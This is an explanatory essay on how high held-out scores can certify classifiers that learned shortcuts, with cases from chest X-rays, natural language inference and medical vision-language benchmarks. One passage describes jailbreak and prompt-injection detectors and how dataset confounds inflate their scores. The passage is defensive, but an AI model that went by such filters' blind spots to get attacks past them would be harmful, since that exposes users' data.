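# How high safety scores can certify a model that learned the wrong concept

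## What a score on held-out data measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and its builders usually judge it by its score on held-out data, the examples they kept out of training. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 on held-out images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases among those images already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The classifier scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one, where the patient is in most danger.

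The 0.87 correctly summarized the model's performance on a test set in which a doctor had already found and treated most of the collapsed lungs. A hospital that wanted help with untreated ones would have expected too much of the model based on that score. Researchers have found similar gaps between test scores and performance in use for models that process language and for the filters that protect AI systems from misuse. Developers may cite such scores in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

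### Training and the random split

Building a classifier starts with labelled examples, such as X-rays marked "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network trained on chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had nearly seven million. For each example, the formula turns the pixels into a score. The training program compares that score with the label and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The labels are the only information about the disease in this procedure, so any pattern in the pixels that goes along with the label will reduce the error, whether or not it has anything to do with lungs.

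A model with millions of parameters can also fit its training examples by memorising them, which doesn't help with new patients. To catch this, builders shuffle the examples and set some aside. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients from two hospital systems into a training group, used 10% to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and kept the remaining 20% for the test. This is a held-in test set, meaning that the model has not seen the examples but they come from the same sources as its training data.

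The shuffle puts each image in either the training data or the test data. It separates patients only if the builders split by patient, as Zech and colleagues did. One of their collections, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 people, so a split by image would have put pictures of the same person on both sides. Hospitals, scanners, staff habits and labelling methods all appear on both sides in roughly the same proportions, because the purpose of shuffling is to make the two sides alike. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, list such splits among the reasons builders overlook faulty models, since the test data carry the same biases as the training data.

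A study protocol for prostate biopsies, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, explains how this happens. Clinics sample their patients in different ways, so slides from one scanner may show more severe cancer than slides from another, and a model can then learn to associate the look of a scanner's images with a grade. The test result will be too optimistic if the test slides have the same imbalance, and the model will do badly if they don't. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) asks developers to consider whether patients, sites and data acquisition create dependence between training and test data. A stricter alternative to a held-in test is a source-held-out test, which uses data from a hospital, dataset or other source that contributed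 nothing to training.

A held-in score estimates how well the model will do on more data of the same kind, from the same places and in the same mix. That is useful to know, but it is narrower than how well the model detects a disease.

### Four ways to score a classifier

Suppose a pneumothorax model gives ten held-in X-rays the made-up scores below, and its users treat any score above 0.5 as an alarm.

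| X-ray | Pneumothorax | Chest drain | Model's score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.95 | yes |
| B | yes | yes | 0.91 | yes |
| C | yes | yes | 0.88 | yes |
| D | yes | yes | 0.84 | yes |
| E | yes | no | 0.30 | no |
| F | no | yes | 0.80 | yes |
| G | no | no | 0.35 | no |
| H | no | no | 0.22 | no |
| I | no | no | 0.15 | no |
| J | no | no | 0.08 | no |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. The model misses E and raises a false alarm on F, so its accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The detection rate, which papers also call recall or sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model flags: four of five, again 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. (Medical papers tend to give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.)

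AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no alarm threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Five positives and five negatives make 25 pairs. A, B, C and D each outscore all five negatives, giving 20 correct pairs. E outscores only H, I and J, giving three more, so the AUC is 23/25, or 0.92.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. About 1.2% of the NIH X-rays carried a pneumonia label, so a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be nearly 99% accurate on them but would detect no cases. A model can also catch most cases and have low accuracy. Zech and colleagues set one model's threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might want. On NIH test images, the model then had an AUC of 0.750, an accuracy of 25.5% and a false-positive rate of about 75%. AUC measures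 how well a model ranks examples, but people who use the model have to work with a single threshold. If a filter checks a million harmless messages a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day.

### Intended concepts, shortcuts and confounders

The table's third column also shows which X-rays had a drain. A rule that ignored the lungs and flagged every X-ray with a drain would make the same ten decisions as the model.

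The intended concept is the distinction the builders want the model to draw, here pneumothorax or no pneumothorax. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on the training sources by using some other cue, here the drain. The two give the same answer on eight of the ten X-rays. The other two X-rays, E and F, are conflict items, examples on which the intended concept and the shortcut give different answers, and the model gets both wrong. A model has learned the wrong concept when its errors are concentrated on the conflict items and match the shortcut's answers, whereas a merely inaccurate model's errors would be scattered over the test set. This model misses pneumothorax in untreated patients and raises an alarm for healthy-looking lungs with a drain beside them. If only one X-ray in a hundred were a conflict item, the same drain rule would be 99% accurate.

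In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network went by position rather than by shape, as people do. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers broke the link between position and label. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and fails even on new data from the same distribution.

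Unlike the toy model, real models seldom rely on a shortcut alone. They can learn part of the intended concept and use a shortcut for the rest. The pneumothorax classifier scored 0.77 on cases without drains, well above chance, so it must have learned to use something besides drains. Some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may also come from label quality rather than from the drain cue, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more reliable for the cases with drains.

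Counting the conflict items also takes work, because datasets rarely record the cue. CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, has no labels for drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second classifier to find the drains, discarded images the classifier was unsure about, and then built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and the other 25%, the conflict items, did not.

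Many shortcuts come from a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the label, which lets a model predict the label without the concept. The standard example is the hospital, which leaves traces in the image. Some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, so the models of Zech and colleagues could do well without judging the lungs alone. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoid beer and which avoid refried beans, and reached AUCs of 0.73 and 0.63, even though knees hold no information about either. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the models relied on confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers, and when the researchers blocked one cue, the model learned another that it had previously ignored.

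Whether a drain or a scanner mark is a shortcut depends on the task. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), the chest tube was an intended concept because the researchers wanted to detect it, and a classifier for standard tubes reached an AUC of 0.977. For a model that is supposed to find new pneumothoraces, the same tube is a shortcut because it is a sign that a doctor has already found the condition. The researchers also compared pneumothorax models on images without tubes. Performance held steady for theirs, while the others lost between 5.3% and 8.8% of AUC.

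How much a model relies on the drain also varies. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a classifier trained on 24,000 images scored 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tested small classifiers built on a newer medical image model and found a smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. Knowing that a dataset contains a shortcut is therefore not enough to tell whether a given model uses it.

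In cancer pathology, a model can rely on a real biological feature that isn't the one it is meant to detect. Mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), another genetic trait of tumours. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a 2026 summary of a study of more than 8,000 patient samples, explains that a model may predict the mutation from MSI and go wrong wherever the two do not coincide. Such a model would be adequate if the task were to detect MSI. In the same study, models were right just over 80% of the time on some tasks, compared with about 75% for a baseline that used only the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assess.

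### Medical imaging, language inference and jailbreak detection

In medical imaging, a model decides from a picture whether a patient has a given finding. The headline score is usually AUC, often reported with a detection rate and specificity. Radiologists, hospitals, regulators and ultimately patients rely on the result. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025, 331 of them in that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. They point out that an authorised device may not be adopted, so the count is weak evidence of how many patients such software affects.

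Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how two sentences relate. Given the premise "Two children are kicking a ball across a muddy field", the hypothesis "Some children are outdoors" follows (entailment), "The field is empty" cannot be true (contradiction), and "The children are brothers" may or may not be (neutral). The usual score is accuracy over the three labels. The intended concept is a relation between two sentences, so a model that predicts the label from only one of them has not learned that concept.

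NLI began as a test of language understanding, and developers now also use it to check a chatbot's answers for hallucinations, which are statements that the chatbot's sources do not support. *HalluScan* (2026) splits an answer into single claims and uses an NLI model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to estimate the probability that the evidence entails each one. The hallucination score is one minus the average probability, so three claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give a score of 0.3. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) instead flags the whole answer if even one claim is confidently contradicted. A single error by the NLI model can therefore make this method flag a sound answer, while averaging reduces the effect of such an error.

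Jailbreak classifiers guard AI systems against misuse. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of malicious input. A harmful request asks for content that the system should refuse to provide. A jailbreak is a request worded to get the system to break its rules. A prompt injection hijacks the system's instructions, often through text planted in an email or document that the system processes for its user. In the broad sense, jailbreak classifiers flag any of the three. Some are separate models that check the text, such as Meta's Llama Guard and PromptGuard 2. Others are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text).

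The usual headline score for these detectors is again AUC, and published figures exceed 0.99 on held-in test sets. Companies that let AI agents handle mail, files and web services depend on these detectors, as do their customers. A missed attack may expose a customer's data, and a false alarm blocks ordinary work. The confounder here is the dataset each text comes from. Developers assemble training data from many collections, and some contain only attacks while others contain only harmless text, such as the corporate emails of the energy company Enron. Any feature that identifies a text as an Enron email therefore also identifies it as harmless, so a classifier can get the label right from the layout of the message.

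## Why two different rules can earn the same score

A filter that recognises Enron emails by their layout and a filter that recognises harmless text will both let a harmless Enron email through. If the two filters give different answers on a share e of the messages, their accuracies can differ by at most e, because on every other message they are both right or both wrong. The difference reaches e only if one filter is right on all the messages where their answers differ, and it is smaller if each is right on some of them.

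If e is 1%, the two filters' accuracies differ by at most one percentage point. If e is zero, their accuracies are equal on any test drawn from the same sources. Ten million test messages then separate the filters no better than ten, because sampling error doesn't cause the tie. A larger test helps when e is small but above zero, because it includes more disputed messages. If one message in 10,000 is disputed, a test of 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance of containing none.

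The bound applies to accuracy, and other measures can show a larger difference between the rules. Suppose 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, and half of those patients have no drain. If a drain rule and a perfect concept rule disagree only on those untreated patients, e is 1% and the accuracies are one point apart. But the drain rule detects only 50% of the pneumothorax cases, while the concept rule detects 100%.

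Training has the same limit. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), when a correlation and the causal relation a model's builders want both hold in the data, the model cannot tell them apart by observing that data. The standard training loss for language models gives identical gradients for the two, so it shifts the parameters in the same direction whichever one the builders intended.

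### One hundred informative items

Suppose a test has 10,000 items, of which 100 are conflict items. A shortcut rule that fails exactly those 100 items scores 99%. A concept rule that makes random errors on 1% of items also scores 99%, give or take a tenth of a percentage point.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Here the observation is a headline score of 99%, rounded to the nearest whole number. Both rules would almost always produce that score, so the ratio is very close to 1 and the score gives no reason to think the model learned one rule rather than the other.

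Conflict items, by contrast, can distinguish the two rules even when models apply them imperfectly. If a model with the right concept gets 95% of these items right and a model with the shortcut gets 5%, a single correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, in favour of the concept. Someone who had thought the shortcut ten times as likely as the concept should now think the concept almost twice as likely as the shortcut. A second correct answer, if independent of the first, brings the combined ratio to 361. A wrong answer favours the shortcut by 19 to 1.

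| What the model learned | Conflict items right (of 100) | Other items right (of 9,900) | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | 95 | 9,805 | 99% |
| The shortcut | 5 | 9,895 | 99% |

So the test may well contain the evidence. It disappears when the builders average 100 informative items with 9,900 that say almost nothing about which rule is at work, and a safety case that cites only the average has discarded it. (The shortcut model even does slightly better on the ordinary items.)

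The figure of 19 depends on the assumed rates. A model that has learned part of the concept might get 40% of the conflict items right while still relying on the shortcut. One correct answer would then give a ratio of about 2.4, and it would take four correct answers for the combined ratio to exceed 19. Conflict items that come from the same patient or the same sentence template also carry less information than the same number of independent items.

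A pattern similar to the one in the table occurs with real data. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained models to decide whether people in the CelebA photo collection have blond hair. The collection has very few blond men, so models can use gender as a shortcut. A standard classifier correctly labelled 92.4% of held-in photos but only 50.5% of those in its worst group, where groups are combinations of hair colour and gender. A version trained on rebalanced data scored 94.1% and 68.9%. The two models differ by less than two points on held-in photos but by more than eighteen on their worst groups.

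### Why training tends to find the shortcut

None of this explains why a model would learn the shortcut instead of the intended rule. If both rules fit the data equally well, one might expect training to pick each about equally often.

Training favours some rules over others because every learning method has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that makes some rules easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. The network in their star-and-moon example could classify by position because it had a separate parameter for each place in the picture. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters everywhere.

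With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, each training example pushes the model's output towards the correct label with a strength proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that label. Once a drain lets the model give the correct label 99% probability, that X-ray exerts a hundredth of the maximum push, and the model has little left to gain from the lungs in that image. Only the conflict items still exert a strong push, and a large network can memorise those.

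Li and colleagues measured this effect on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or non-toxic. In a standard classifier, the gradients from the majority group, where the shortcut works, quickly vanished. The gradients from the minority group started high and eventually decayed too.

Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to produce simple rules rather than complicated ones, is a related explanation. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary it needs to separate the classes. They then built a training set of 50,000 images in which either of two cues was enough to identify the class. Each image had a handwritten digit stacked on a photo of a vehicle. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a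 one with a truck.

Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers replaced the digits with random ones, but stayed the same when they replaced the vehicles. The networks had ignored the vehicles, although a network trained on the vehicles alone was right 95.4% of the time. Because digit and vehicle always agreed in the original data, a digit rule and a perfect vehicle rule would have given the same answer on every image, and no test drawn from that data could have shown which one a network was using.

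In another experiment, the shortcut was less accurate. Shah and colleagues used synthetic data in which a simple feature predicted 95% of labels and several complex features each predicted all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, but networks trained with it relied on it alone and reached about 95%. A builder who didn't know that 100% was possible would probably have been satisfied with that.

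It is less clear how far these results carry over to ordinary data. Shah and colleagues present the wider claim as a conjecture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one and prove the bias, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digit-and-vehicle task with a method that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features. It found networks that do use the vehicle, so networks need not ignore the harder cue completely.

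*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses when a simplified network learns a shortcut faster than the intended feature. Early in training, this happens if the shortcut's strength, multiplied by (2a − 1), exceeds the strength of the intended feature, where a is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. At 95% agreement the multiplier is 0.9, so the shortcut needs to be only slightly stronger than the intended feature. At 75% the multiplier is 0.5, so the shortcut has to be more than twice as strong.

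*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) considers a harder concept, in which the label depends on whether two inputs match and neither input predicts it alone. When a simple linear shortcut is also present, an amount of data that would otherwise be enough to learn the concept no longer is.

More data can help, but only if it contains enough exceptions to the shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best rule minimises its own length plus the length of a list of corrections. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to write down, the full concept takes 1,000, and each exception to the shortcut adds a 10-bit correction. After 90 exceptions, the concept becomes the shorter description. If 1% of examples are exceptions, that takes 9,000 examples. If none are,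 the shortcut remains shorter however much data is added. In the paper's experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks changed features in the order the theory predicts. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which more data lets a model learn a complicated but unreliable cue that it would not have learned from a smaller dataset.

There is no obvious part of the network to repair afterwards. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), Tsoy and Konstantinov trained parts of image networks on clean data and parts on data with a planted cue. The early layers mostly encoded the cue, and the later layers mostly lost the features that work on clean data. Because the pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures, Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt that a general fix exists.

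### Identical training, different rules

The preference for simple rules is too weak to determine which rule a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-in data. Its simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate and how long a patient stays infectious. Early case counts show only how fast infections grow. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with 5 infectious days gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.4 with 10 days, because 0.5 − 1/5 and 0.4 − 1/10 both equal 0.3. The paper shows two such fits that match the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

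To look for the same thing in image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on the photo collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters. Their accuracy on the ordinary test photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

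D'Amour and colleagues found the same instability in a case that, unlike pixelation, involves a shortcut. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT on natural language inference, again varying only the seeds. All scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. The researchers also tested them on HANS, where a hypothesis can reuse the premise's words without following from it. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Choosing the model with the highest standard score would have been almost no help in finding one that did well on HANS.

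Scale may reduce the problem without removing it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models trained from different seeds converged again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, found large differences between seeds even in a model whose language component was four times the size of the original. Across six seeds, the smaller model's word error rate varied by 0.04 points on held-in recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection. The larger model's varied by 0.06 and 2.66 points, but this somewhat understates its variation because it had only three seeds, and fewer runs tend to give a narrower range.

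D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the shortcut is the best predictor on the training sources. Dermatologists sometimes draw ink marks around lesions they suspect are cancerous, and they may know things about the patient that the photo doesn't show. If so, a model that ignores the ink will score lower on held-in photos than one that uses it, and choosing by headline score will select the wrong model. Under underspecification, a better model may score just as high. The researchers retrained a kidney injury prediction model after removing time stamps, which are linked to staff routines, from the hospital records, and its held-in performance stayed the same.

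### Models that have to account for the whole input

If a model in standard training stops learning new cues once it has a sufficient one, one remedy is a task for which no single cue is sufficient. The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns what inputs with each label look like. To classify an X-ray, it would calculate how probable that picture is among X-rays with a pneumothorax and among those without, then weight each probability by how common that class is. A drain accounts for only a small part of the picture, so the model must also learn the rest.

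Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on five datasets, using image generators for the pictures and a small language model for the text. The harder test used the worst-scoring group for three of the datasets, slides from a new hospital for the Camelyon tissue dataset, and the worst-scoring region in a later period for the FMoW satellite images.

| Collection | Standard, held-in | Standard, harder test | Generative, held-in | Generative, harder test |
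|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photos) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative models did better on all five harder tests. On CelebA and CivilComments they had lower held-in scores, so a builder choosing by those scores would have picked the model that relied more on the shortcut. The difference seems to come from the training objective rather than the architecture. When Li and colleagues trained the same language model on CivilComments both ways, its worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with standard training and 61.4% with the generative objective.

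These models still have large gaps between their scores on the two kinds of test, and Li and colleagues say they currently take too much computing to be practical. Their advantage isn't guaranteed either. In a simulation, a simple generative method gave almost no weight to the shortcut after 16 examples, while its discriminative counterpart needed thousands. But when the researchers made the intended feature noisier, the generative method did worse on both kinds of test. It gives most weight to the feature that goes most consistently with the label, which may not be the one the builders intended.

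### Whether a predictive cue can be the wrong one

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to doubt the assumption so far that some cues are illegitimate. Builders train a classifier to be accurate, and for that purpose an animal's ears are no more natural a cue than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. The researchers altered each training photo almost invisibly, so that an existing model would put it in a different category, and relabelled it to match. A photo that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the training set looked mislabelled. A new model trained on these photos still got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photos right when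 the new categories were random, and 43.7% when each original category always received the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%. The nearly invisible patterns must therefore carry information about the true categories.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the result but found that some alterations that fool a model exploit a blind spot in that one trained copy rather than a predictive pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes predictive patterns tied to features people would recognise from those that are unrelated artifacts of the dataset, though both kinds will raise a held-in score.

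The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is convincing, but it shows only that the cues work on data from the same source. Chest drains work there too. The drain is the wrong cue only because the model is meant for untreated patients, and the data doesn't include that plan. Ilyas and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that builders who want models to use features meaningful to humans will have to put human assumptions into the training explicitly.

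Choosing conflict items for a test also requires first saying what the intended concept is and which cue might be standing in for it. In the star-and-moon example, varying the size of the shapes would expose a model that counts white pixels, but not one that goes by position. Passing one such test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 language models, results on one stress test mostly had little correlation with results on another.

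A test at a new hospital assumes that the illegitimate cues are the ones that change from place to place, even though it seems to need no list of suspected cues. If the new hospital also puts drains in most of its pneumothorax patients before X-raying them, the drain rule will do well there too.

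## Tests that remove the necessary input

To run a partial-input test, the tester only has to identify a part of the input that nobody could do the task without. The test doesn't require a list of suspected cues or data from a second hospital. In natural language inference, the necessary part is the premise. If a model trained without premises still labels hypotheses much better than chance, the hypotheses must contain cues that reveal the labels.

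Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, divide the procedure into four steps. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. The score to beat is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy from always giving the most common label. With three equally common labels, that is 33%.

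### How crowd workers gave the labels away

Stanford researchers released SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, in 2015. It has about 570,000 sentence pairs, with premises taken from captions of Flickr photos. The researchers showed each caption to crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) and asked them to write three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. MultiNLI later used the same method with premises from other kinds of text, including fiction, letters and telephone speech.

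People who write many such sentences fall into habits, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found those habits in the word counts. For an entailed sentence, workers often made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an "animal" or a guitar to an "instrument". For a neutral one, they added a detail or a motive, so "tall", "sad" and "because" became signs of that label. For a contradiction, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said the person in the photo was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Sentence length was related to the label too. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, while a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.

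The instructions may have caused some of this. In their example, two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors", puppies running "to catch a stick", and pets sitting on a couch.

Each of these sentences is labelled correctly, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem, which is how often each word occurs with each label. To measure it, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

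In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). The figures below are test-set accuracies, except for MultiNLI's, which are from its development set.

| Dataset | How the pairs came about | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% |
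| MultiNLI | Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | People labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Programs converted older data | 86.6% | 65.4% |
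| FN+ | Programs converted older data | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Programs converted older data | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets and learned only to repeat the most common label on the other four. Its largest relative gains were on the two datasets whose hypotheses people were asked to write. It doubled the baseline's score on SNLI and beat it by more than half on MultiNLI, compared with about a third on SPR.

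A hypothesis-only model can score high for different reasons. In FN+, the reason is clearly an artifact. A program made the sentences by swapping a word for a supposed paraphrase, and bad swaps often left bad grammar, which the model seems to have taken as a sign of "not entailed". The reason is less clear in SPR. Its hypotheses include statements such as "Experts were sentient", which most people would call true without any context, and the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6%). Poliak and colleagues point out that using such regularities of the real world isn't strictly wrong. But it means that much of SPR can't measure whether a model relates two sentences.

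Replacing the crowd workers with language models makes the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and a third of SNLI's training captions. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 45,000 contradictions. A classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, so the two datasets share some of the patterns that reveal the label. When Proebsting and Poliak checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's, so a comparison of label quality would have slightly favored GPT-4's dataset even though its labels are easier to predict from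 the hypothesis alone.

### Medical questions without the images

Vision-language models take both images and text. A typical medical test item for them has an image, a question that may include some patient history, and a list of answer options. The image should be necessary to answer the question. To test this, researchers usually leave the image out of a finished model's prompt, without retraining the model.

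Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with questions from two medical journals. On those from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with images and 67.6% without. On those from *JAMA*, it scored 86.6% and 82.9%. This needn't be a scandal, since a patient's history often does point to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore picked out 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Guessing would give 20%. GPT-5 got 37.7% of them right without images and 66.3% with them. (GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it frequently declined to answer, which is arguably what a doctor would want.)

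The answer options are part of the explanation. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With images, its score rose to 90.9%, because the wrong answers were easy to rule out. Without images, the model had apparently been relying on which options tend to appear together or with a given question. It may also have memorised some items, since many are public.

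In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy with images. This ratio, which Asadi and colleagues call the mirage score, ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

The ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, a model that scored 80% with images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%. Asadi and colleagues also write that accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy from adding them in every combination of model and benchmark. Their question counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, at least in the run they used for filtering. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA,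 it answered 32.1% of questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points.

Their most striking result came from retraining a model, as in the NLI studies. They took Qwen2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's private test set, it outscored every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

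We can infer little about radiologists from this result, because they presumably hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. But it does show that a program could top this ranking and still be useless in a clinic. The program also wrote explanations describing features of X-rays it had never received. Some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so reading them wouldn't have revealed that the program had no X-rays.

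### Answering as if the image were there

Benchmark builders have tried to remove questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark with 30 subjects, accuracy was higher without the notice in 23 subjects, lower in five and equal in two.

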